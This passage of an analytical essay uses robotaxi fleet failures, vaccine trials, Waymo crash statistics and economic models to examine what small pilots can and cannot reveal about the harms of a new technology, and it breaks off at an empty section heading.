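A pilot with 10 cars over 100 days has a 63 per cent chance of revealing at least one independent fault. It has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the shared fault, and even then officials will see only ten stalled cars. The pilot is therefore more likely to miss a fault that can stop the whole fleet than one that affects cars independently.

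Officials can sometimes foresee such a failure. Citing cases in which several cars stopped together, the October 2023 presentation warned about power cuts that disable traffic lights, mobile network failures that cut cars off from their remote staff, and software faults that affect a whole fleet.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's (2026) account to the CPUC, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above the usual number and the answers slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

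SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a city hearing in March 2026, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Ordinary traffic caused some of those stops, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with that percentage. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology law.

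The stops still did harm. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. SFMTA says its records are incomplete and the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights.

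Waymo's account of a surge at 5 p.m. does not explain why firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from the size of the fleet. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo said its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. But both the fleet and the outage were larger this time. If Waymo kept the same ratio of remote workers to cars as it grew, a small fleet might have suffered the same delays but blocked fewer streets. If it let the ratio fall, growth would have helped cause the delays too. Waymo declined to disclose the ratio at the March hearing.

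Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in another power cut, but a different shared fault could still stop the fleet.

### Congestion, dependence and market concentration

When many cars stop, they also obstruct each other. The comment from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might need to free them in a particular order. Congestion can grow much faster than the fleet because the number of possible pairs of cars does. A fleet of 30 has 435 possible pairs and a fleet of 829 has 343,206, although most pairs will never meet. The congestion can also delay people who never use robotaxis. SFMTA cites a case study of the Market Street subway in which one 15-minute delay caused two and a half hours of further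 congestion.

Dependence on robotaxis grows more slowly. If a 30-car pilot shuts down, its passengers can take a taxi or a bus, but once people have sold their cars and taxi firms have closed, a suspension may leave them stranded, perhaps during an emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire. People trying to leave could then be without their usual transport, and the stopped cars could block the roads.

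Market concentration makes both problems worse. If one company runs all the cars, a fault in its software can stop the entire service. Two companies with unrelated software would seldom fail together, though a network outage could still stop both if they depend on the same mobile network. A dominant company may also have less reason to cooperate with local officials. SFMTA finds that companies work with it most closely when a decision on their permits is pending.

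San Francisco's experience shows that the same early deployment can overstate some harms, much of which may shrink with time, and miss the worst harm because the fleet is still too small for it to appear. On Cruise's figures, a regulator who extrapolated from the first months of 2023 would have expected too many stuck cars per mile later on. But a regulator who watched a small fleet cope with a few dark traffic lights would have had little idea of what several hundred cars might do in a blackout.

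## What a small deployment can and cannot show

A pilot in which nobody comes to harm does not prove that a technology is safe, but it does limit how dangerous the technology can be. Suppose each use has the same small chance *p* of causing a certain harm, independently of every other use. The chance of getting through *n* uses without that harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

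(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known to statisticians as the rule of three. After 300 uses without harm, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below 1 in 100.

The same rule implies that a pilot needs about 3,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harm that affects one user in 1,000.

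### Vaccine trials and rare side effects

About 21,700 people received Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine in its main trial. If none of them had a particular side effect, its rate was probably below 3 in 21,700, or about 1 in 7,200. Nearly as many people received AstraZeneca's vaccine in its American trial.

Once countries began using AstraZeneca's vaccine widely, doctors noticed a rare, sometimes fatal disorder that combined blood clots with a low platelet count. British regulators recorded about 15 cases per million first doses. At that rate, a trial with 21,700 recipients would have a 28 per cent chance of including at least one case. It would need about 200,000 recipients for a 95 per cent chance.

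One case would not have proved much either, because people also get blood clots without a vaccine. If a condition normally affects 1 person in 10,000 during a trial and a vaccine doubles that risk, researchers need about 235,000 people in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Vaccine makers sometimes run unusually large trials to look for a specific danger. Wyeth withdrew a rotavirus vaccine in 1999 because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 infant in 10,000, and the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each tested theirs in a trial of more than 60,000 infants.

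Pfizer's trial was easily large enough to measure the vaccine's direct benefit. Eight people in the vaccine group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. Since Covid-19 was common and the clotting disorder was very rare, a trial could show whether a vaccine worked long before it could rule out such a rare harm.

### How many miles without a death?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

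Showing that they are better takes much longer. If the human rate is λ₀ and the cars' true rate is λ₁, the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, is

*n* = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]².

Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the miles needed, so small improvements are extremely hard to prove. Showing that cars had halved the death rate would take roughly 1.1 billion miles of driving. For a 5 per cent improvement, Kalra and Paddock put the figure at 215 billion.

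| What the cars must show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if there are no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles is also enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, two to 578 million, and ten to nearly 1.6 billion.

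A small fleet cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles in a reasonable time. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles, but 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. She concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. People could die during that test, since cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill about three people over 275 million miles.

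Waymo's growth has shown how much fleet size matters. When the company was giving about 50,000 rides a week, the engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. It now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been involved in at least one fatal crash.

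### Waymo's crash record

Over those 271 million miles, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. That works out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the human benchmark, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58.

The benchmark starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving.

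Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Under-reporting may vary from city to city, but even without this correction, Waymo's injury reduction would be about 74 per cent. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction.

The strongest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). They had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, and their judgements were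 subjective, but two or three of them assessed every crash.

The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, perhaps partly because the human rate used for San Francisco covered a much wider area that includes Oakland. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, but that result came from two crashes in little more than half a million miles, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how safe the cars were there.

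Empty cars complicate the comparison because fewer people can be hurt when one crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly serious crashes involving driverless cars from several companies with similar crashes by human drivers. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of the human crashes and 28 per cent of the driverless ones. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the Waymo.

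### Two deaths are too few to judge

Some researchers are still not convinced that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported in January that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, noted that this gave Waymo a higher death rate than American drivers, who travel about 80 million miles per death. But he said Waymo had not driven far enough for clear conclusions.

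With only two events, the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 0.19 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the human rate of 1.25 is well inside it.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics count one death against the miles of both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, Raifman's calculation counts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone, regardless of who was at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas in August in which another car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

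The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on the streets they use is now strong, since two methods agree and the difference is large. Nobody can yet say whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars have driven too few miles. Koopman has suggested that about 2 billion miles would be enough.

### Why 271 million miles are not one sample

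The rule of three assumes that every use carries the same risk. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and a new version could be better or worse than the last. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo pools the versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and points out that recent miles make up most of the total.

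Regulators can reset the count with each new version when they track injuries, but for deaths they have to pool versions or rely on other tests. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets a major update every eight weeks would drive 32 million miles on each version. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a version would have about 21 injury crashes, enough for a regulator to notice if the rate doubled. But if a version had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would still be more than eight times the human rate.

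The roads differ as well. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that Waymo's cars use, but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its reduction relative to human drivers ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark changes. A regulator who applied the Phoenix percentage to San Francisco would have been too pessimistic, and one who did the reverse would have been too optimistic.

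Insurers face the same problem when they set prices in a city with little data. They often give the city's own record a weight of *w*/(*w* + *K*) and give the rest to the average of all cities, where *w* is the amount of exposure in the city and *K* is large when the records are noisy or the cities differ little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this method to 116 million Waymo miles in four cities. The cities' own records got weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. A new city has no record, and Jang warns against treating it as a random draw from the same distribution as the old ones.

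Expansion can also take a technology into conditions that its record does not cover. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Nusca reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several of them entered a construction closure.

### Pilots in favourable places

Companies and governments rarely choose pilot sites at random. They tend to start where people are keen, the staff are good or the conditions are easy, so the results may be better than they would be elsewhere.

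Hunt Allcott measured this effect in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015). The company Opower sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million American households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101. The predictions were substantially too high, even though the ten trials were large and well run. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had joined earlier, and their customers responded more. Utilities also began with the households that used the most energy, so the effect fell when they included others.

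More pilots in similar places would not have solved this problem. A regulator can reduce it by choosing some sites at random, or by requiring at least one where the developer expects poor results. If that is too risky at first, the regulator should treat the first difficult site as a new pilot.

### Effects between users

Even a representative pilot can give misleading results if one person's use affects other people. An ordinary randomised trial compares people who get a treatment with people who don't, on the assumption that the treatment doesn't affect the second group.

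Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and a programme helps 100 of them apply for jobs. If the programme creates no jobs, but five jobs go to assisted jobseekers instead of unassisted ones, employment rises by 5 percentage points in the assisted group and falls by 5 in the unassisted group. A trial comparing the two groups will show a gain of 10 points, although total employment in the town has not changed.

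Researchers can detect such effects with a cluster trial, which randomises whole places. In a study published in 2009, Dipika Sur and colleagues divided part of Kolkata into 80 clusters and offered residents either a typhoid vaccine or a hepatitis A vaccine, depending on the cluster. Typhoid was 61 per cent less common among people who took the typhoid vaccine than among those who took the other one. It was also 44 per cent less common among their unvaccinated neighbours, though the margin of error was wide. A trial that spread the same doses thinly across the city would probably have missed the neighbours' benefit. The malaria vaccine pilots in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi also introduced the vaccine area by area.

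A varied-saturation trial goes a step further. Researchers first assign each place a share of people to treat, *s*, and then choose at random who gets the treatment there. Let *T*(*s*) be the average result for treated people and *U*(*s*) the average for untreated people in the same place. *U*(0) is then the average in places with no treatment at all. Three comparisons matter:

- *U*(*s*) − *U*(0) is the effect on people who were not treated.
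- *T*(*s*) − *U*(0) is the full effect on people who were.
- *sT*(*s*) + (1 − *s*)*U*(*s*) − *U*(0) is the average effect on everyone.

In the jobs example, the last of these is zero, as it should be.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran such a trial, published in 2013, of job-search help for educated young people in France. They assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of those eligible. After eight months, people offered the help were more likely to have stable jobs. But the gains soon faded, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers who had not been offered the help, especially where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

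This design could also distinguish between Programmes A and B in the first section, whose records were identical until coverage passed 60 per cent. If the threshold is for coverage within each town, a government could try several levels of coverage in a few towns that together hold 1 per cent of the population. The towns at 80 per cent would show a benefit under A and none under B. If the benefit depends on national coverage, as it might for a payment system that people use mainly with distant strangers, a trial in a few towns will not reveal it.

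Cluster trials need many more people than trials that randomize individuals, because people in the same place tend to have similar results. With *m* people in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their results, a cluster trial provides as much information as an individually randomized trial with 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times fewer people. For example, with a correlation of 0.001, twenty towns of 10,000 people provide about as much information as 18,000 independent people, rather than 200,000. Such a trial is therefore a poor way to look for rare side effects, even if it measures effects between users well.

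### What a pilot shows well

Small tests are very good at exposing gross failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, 1,000 miles of driving would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one crash, and a public pilot would not be needed to reject the system.

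Pilots also reveal common harms. Cruise's cars got stuck and needed a retrieval crew about once every 11,500 miles in early 2023, so California's minimum of 50,000 miles for a phase of testing would almost certainly have shown the problem. But that distance is too short to reveal much about injuries, because a car that drove it without an injury crash could still have an injury-crash rate 16 times as high as Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

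A pilot can also show whether anyone would notice a harm that appears later. In early 2021, Norwegian doctors identified the clotting disorder from five cases among about 130,000 people given AstraZeneca's vaccine. They recognised an unusual combination of symptoms and knew roughly how many people had been vaccinated.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, called the cars safer "on a limited scale" but said that the American data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents and then read the descriptions one by one, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies published little or nothing about their mileage.

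A regulator can test a monitoring system during the pilot by comparing two independent lists of incidents. Suppose a robotaxi company lists 40 blocked fire engines and the fire department lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The company has recorded two-thirds of the department's cases. If it catches the same share of all cases, the true total is about 60, and ten are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, since both lists are likely to miss the same brief or minor incidents. If the lists hardly overlap, the regulator should fix the reporting before allowing more cars.

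## When an early loss is worth bearing

The argument for expanding a technology after a disappointing pilot has four premises: the later benefit is real, the technology cannot deliver it without early use, early use will teach people enough to decide whether to continue, and the loss in the meantime is limited.

### The value of being able to stop

Programmes A and B show how much the last two premises matter. Suppose the government tries 65 per cent coverage for a year, knowing that any benefit should have appeared by then. A loses 1.8 that year and B loses 3.3. Full coverage for the next ten years would gain 8 a year with A or lose 4 a year with B. If the government has to continue whatever it finds, it should start only if the chance that it has A is at least 36 per cent. If it can stop after the first year, a 4 per cent chance is enough.

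Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify holding back from an irreversible project, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Here it favours starting, because the government can use the first year to find out, at a small loss, which programme it has.

The 4 per cent figure should also make a regulator uneasy. If the developer promised a gain of 80 a year instead of 8, a 0.4 per cent chance of achieving it would be enough to justify the trial. By this arithmetic a big enough promise can justify almost any trial, so the regulator needs some reason to believe in the benefit other than its size.

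### Cars that are slightly safer than people

The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting is Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report. It compares releasing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early release saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, and more in the long term in all of them.

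In one example, people can buy self-driving cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. If regulators instead hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, buyers trust them more and the cars reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

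A rough reconstruction shows which assumptions the result depends on. It assumes that the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line to 80 per cent and stays there, that their safety also improves in a straight line, and that annual road deaths would otherwise stay constant. If that constant is set so that early release saves 1.1 million lives, waiting saves about 570,000, close to RAND's figure. The remaining rows of the table are variations on the early release and are not RAND's results.

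| Policy | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 1,100,000 |
| Wait until 2040, when the cars are 90% safer | 570,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% only by 2040 | 1,080,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, no progress until 2040, then an update makes every car 90% safer | 960,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, no progress ever | 130,000 |
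| Release in 2020 at 20% *more dangerous*, reaching 90% safer by 2035 | 1,090,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 20% more dangerous, no progress ever, no withdrawal | −250,000 |

Learning on the road contributes surprisingly little here, because waiting also produces nearly perfect cars, but five years later. Early release does better mainly because people replace their cars slowly. With early release, the new cars already cover 40 per cent of miles by 2040, compared with none under waiting.

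This partly answers the objection that developers could improve their cars through simulation instead. If they can, early use is less necessary for learning, but a 20-year wait would still lead to a great many more deaths. The case for early release does require that the cars improve somehow and that cars already sold receive the improvements. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the rate of improvement and the "upgradeability" of the cars among the assumptions that users of their model must supply.

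RAND's main example also involves no net early loss, since the cars save lives from the start. The last two rows of the table do start with a loss. If the cars begin 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and improve on schedule, they cause about 260 extra deaths before becoming safer in the third year. The number is small because few people own one yet. If the cars never improve, starting small limits the loss only if regulators are prepared to withdraw them. They cause about 2,600 extra deaths if withdrawn after five years, and about 250,000 by 2070 if never withdrawn.

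### Objections to the RAND estimate

Groves told Medical Xpress, in *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". Waymo's record since then counts against this. The company reached its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes after driving less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. It seems to have passed the 75 per cent bar, at least for injuries on the streets it uses. This took a lot of testing and the use of public roads, but Waymo did it with a fairly small fleet and without first selling a mediocre car to millions of people.

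The blog Driverless Revolution (2017) questioned the assumption that the cars would take decades to spread. If nearly perfect cars went on sale in 2040 and reached 80 per cent of miles in 10 years instead of 30, waiting would save about 940,000 lives in the reconstruction, and most of the advantage of early release would disappear. The agreement of all 500 scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because Kalra and Groves chose the range of assumptions without trying to predict which were likely. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

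The same blog objected that the early-release policy relies on someone credible recognising when the cars become safer than people. Using the previous section's formula for road deaths, proving a 10 per cent improvement would take about 51 billion miles, or roughly 700 million if injuries are used as a proxy for deaths. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell when the cars were safer. So a regulator who tries to release cars that are 10 per cent safer than people may release some that are 10 per cent more dangerous.

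Kalra and Groves also worried about the public's reaction. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and that the best policy probably lay between releasing cars that were just better than average and waiting for near-perfection. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* quotes Groves's fear that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". But a 20-year freeze would leave the country about where the waiting policy would, so the risk of backlash is a poor reason to wait 20 years, though it may be a good reason to wait two. In the reconstruction, a two-year delay leads to about 75,000 more deaths by 2070 and a 20-year freeze to about 530,000 more, so the delay saves lives on balance if it removes a freeze risk of more than about 14 per cent.

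Koopman's objection is harder to answer with a calculation. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that reducing total harm is only the starting point for deciding whether a car is safe enough. He had also told Congress, in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), that the promised benefits would arrive only if companies could make the cars safe and reliable at scale, which might take 5 years or 25. He said companies had significant incentives to cut corners. If permissive rules strengthen those incentives, a car released early is less likely to improve, and the rows in which the car never improves become more relevant.

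On balance, RAND's work is good evidence against holding back self-driving cars until they are nearly perfect, if that would take decades. It is much weaker evidence for releasing them at the first sign that they are safer than human drivers, because a short delay does less harm than a long one and may lead to better cars.

### Does time reveal harm, or does use?

RAND's scenarios take the cars' future safety as given. But regulators usually have to find out whether a new technology is harmful at all, and economists disagree about how they find out.

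Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, and an industry that is using it at the time may be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. Let the initial probability be µ, and suppose that a disaster, if there is to be one, arrives at a rate of λ a year. After *t* quiet years the probability is

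µe^(−λ*t*) / [µe^(−λ*t*) + 1 − µ].

In the numerical example, µ is 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so the probability falls to 13 per cent after 10 years, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40. It falls just as fast if no industry uses the technology. An industry that waits gives up some output but learns as much as it would have by going ahead.

In that example, Acemoglu and Lensman find that the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8. The more promising technology should be adopted more slowly because they assume that damage grows with capability. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the gain lies far in the future.

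Some of the delay comes from their other assumptions. They assume that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. Their formula implies that the first industry would switch after about 18 years in the slower-growing case and 9 in the faster one. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology would be stuck with it, and that damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The 40 and 60 years illustrate the argument and are not forecasts.

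In Gans's model, a harm can be discovered only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The regulator initially believes the technology is harmful with probability µ, and multiplies second-period results by δ, a number below 1, because they come later.

Suppose that adoption is reversible and the regulator allows full use at once. The expected result in the first period is *b* − µ*d*. Full use always reveals a harm in this model, so a harmful technology is withdrawn and brings nothing in the second period, while a safe one brings *b*. Full use is worthwhile if

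*b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b* > 0.

Collecting the terms in µ gives (1 + δ)*b* > µ(*d* + δ*b*), or

µ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper gives the denominator as *d* − δ*b*, but the payoff in its proof implies *d* + δ*b*. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the correct limit on the chance of harm is 39 per cent, while the printed formula gives 61 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, adoption would fall within the printed limit but lose 0.55 on average.

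If the regulator could learn nothing from use, the limit would be *b*/*d*, or 25 per cent. Between 25 and 39 per cent, an expected early loss is worth bearing for what the regulator learns. At 35 per cent, for example, the expected loss is 0.4 in the first period and the expected gain is 0.585 in the second, a net gain of about 0.19.

If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on the regulator's initial outlook. A regulator who was inclined to adopt the technology anyway should begin with less, to avoid being stuck with a harmful one. A somewhat pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise have refused, may do better to allow a little use and see what happens. Gans therefore recommends speed only in some cases. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption that learning does not depend on use by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they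 acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might add to the risk.

Which model fits depends on the harm. A developer can test whether an AI system helps novices make biological weapons without offering it to the public, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn". Gans's argument is stronger for harms that arise when people change their behaviour. Laboratory tests can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether pupils who use it will lose interest in school or learn more because they have a personal tutor. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as an example of a place where AI might be impossible to remove once it has spread. If both arguments are right, a country has to try AI in schools to find out what it does, but should start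 with only some of them.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, concludes that unless people are very worried to begin with, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it. Another reason to go slowly, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo, is that researchers and governments may use the time to develop protections. They also point out that some side effects appear only after both enough use and enough time, so neither a large month-long launch nor years in a laboratory would reveal them.

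### A pilot that brings harm and no benefit

Gans's model has a proportional benefit. A threshold benefit makes a pilot less attractive, because people bear its harm and get nothing in return.

This example uses the same numbers as before: *b* = 1, *d* = 4, δ = 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance that the technology is harmful. A pilot at 10 per cent of full use brings no benefit. If the technology is harmful, the pilot does a tenth of the full-scale damage and reveals the harm with probability *q*. The regulator then expands use unless it has found harm.

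Suppose first that nobody can reverse adoption. An immediate full launch has an expected value of 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0 in each period, so it is worth 0 overall. The pilot costs 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 in the first period. Three things can happen in the second:

- The technology is safe (75 per cent), and expanding it gains 1.
- It is harmful and the pilot exposed this (25 per cent × *q*), so the regulator holds it at 10 per cent and loses 0.4.
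- It is harmful and the pilot missed this (25 per cent × (1 − *q*)), so the regulator expands it and loses 3.

The value of the pilot is therefore −0.1 + 0.9 × [0.75 − 0.1*q* − 0.75(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to −0.1 + 0.585*q*.

If adoption is reversible, a regulator who finds harm loses nothing in the second period. The pilot is then worth −0.1 + 0.675*q*, and the full launch is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The table also includes a laboratory test that takes up the first period, harms nobody and has a 60 per cent chance of exposing a harm.

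| First step | Adoption irreversible | Adoption reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Full launch | 0 | +0.68 |
| Pilot, 60% chance of exposing harm | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Pilot, 10% chance of exposing harm | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Laboratory test, 60% chance of exposing harm | +0.41 | +0.41 |

The two pilots do the same damage in the first period and differ only in how much we learn from them. If adoption is irreversible, running a pilot is better than not starting only if it has at least a 17 per cent chance of exposing a harm. The less informative pilot has a lower chance than that, so it isn't worth running even though its small size limits the damage. It would be worth +0.06 if the benefit were proportional.

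Gans assumes that a pilot with 10 per cent of full use has a 10 per cent chance of exposing harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow small releases to have a more than proportional chance of being informative. In their model, if only full use is certain to be informative, a release to a share *s* of the population has a probability *s*^α of producing information, where α is between 0 and 1. A 10 per cent pilot has a 32 per cent chance at α = 0.5, and the 60 per cent chance in the table at α = 0.22. Theory can't determine the value of α, which is lower for common harms than for rare ones.

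A laboratory test that is as likely as the pilot to expose the harm is better, because nobody suffers while it runs. If adoption is irreversible, the good pilot is better than the laboratory test only when the test has less than about a 37 per cent chance of exposing the harm. In practice, the disagreement between Gans and those who would rather wait depends on how likely laboratory tests are to expose the harm. A developer who asks for early use should therefore have to show what the available tests would miss.

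### When a full launch beats a pilot

A reversible full launch is worth +0.68, which seems to be a reason to skip pilots altogether. Its value is high because it reaches the threshold at once, so the benefit offsets the expected harm in the first period, and because it is certain to expose any harm before the second. Even a pilot that never missed a harm would be worth only about +0.58, since it would delay the benefit.

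These assumptions favour the full launch. If it had less than a 45 per cent chance of exposing the harm within the first period, the good pilot would do better. The full launch would still do better than the good pilot if a harmful technology might prove impossible to remove, provided the chance of this was the same at any scale and below about 60 per cent.

The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. One time in four, the full launch exposes everyone to a harmful technology for a whole period, for a net loss of 3. The regulator can then end the use but may not be able to undo the harm. When economists call adoption reversible, they usually mean only that the use can stop. For example, a city can remove a fleet of driverless cars in a day, but it can't reverse the deaths they have already caused.

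Gans's policy advice is more cautious than the full launch in his model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he calls for more small-scale experiments to identify harms early enough to limit the damage.

### What two-period models omit

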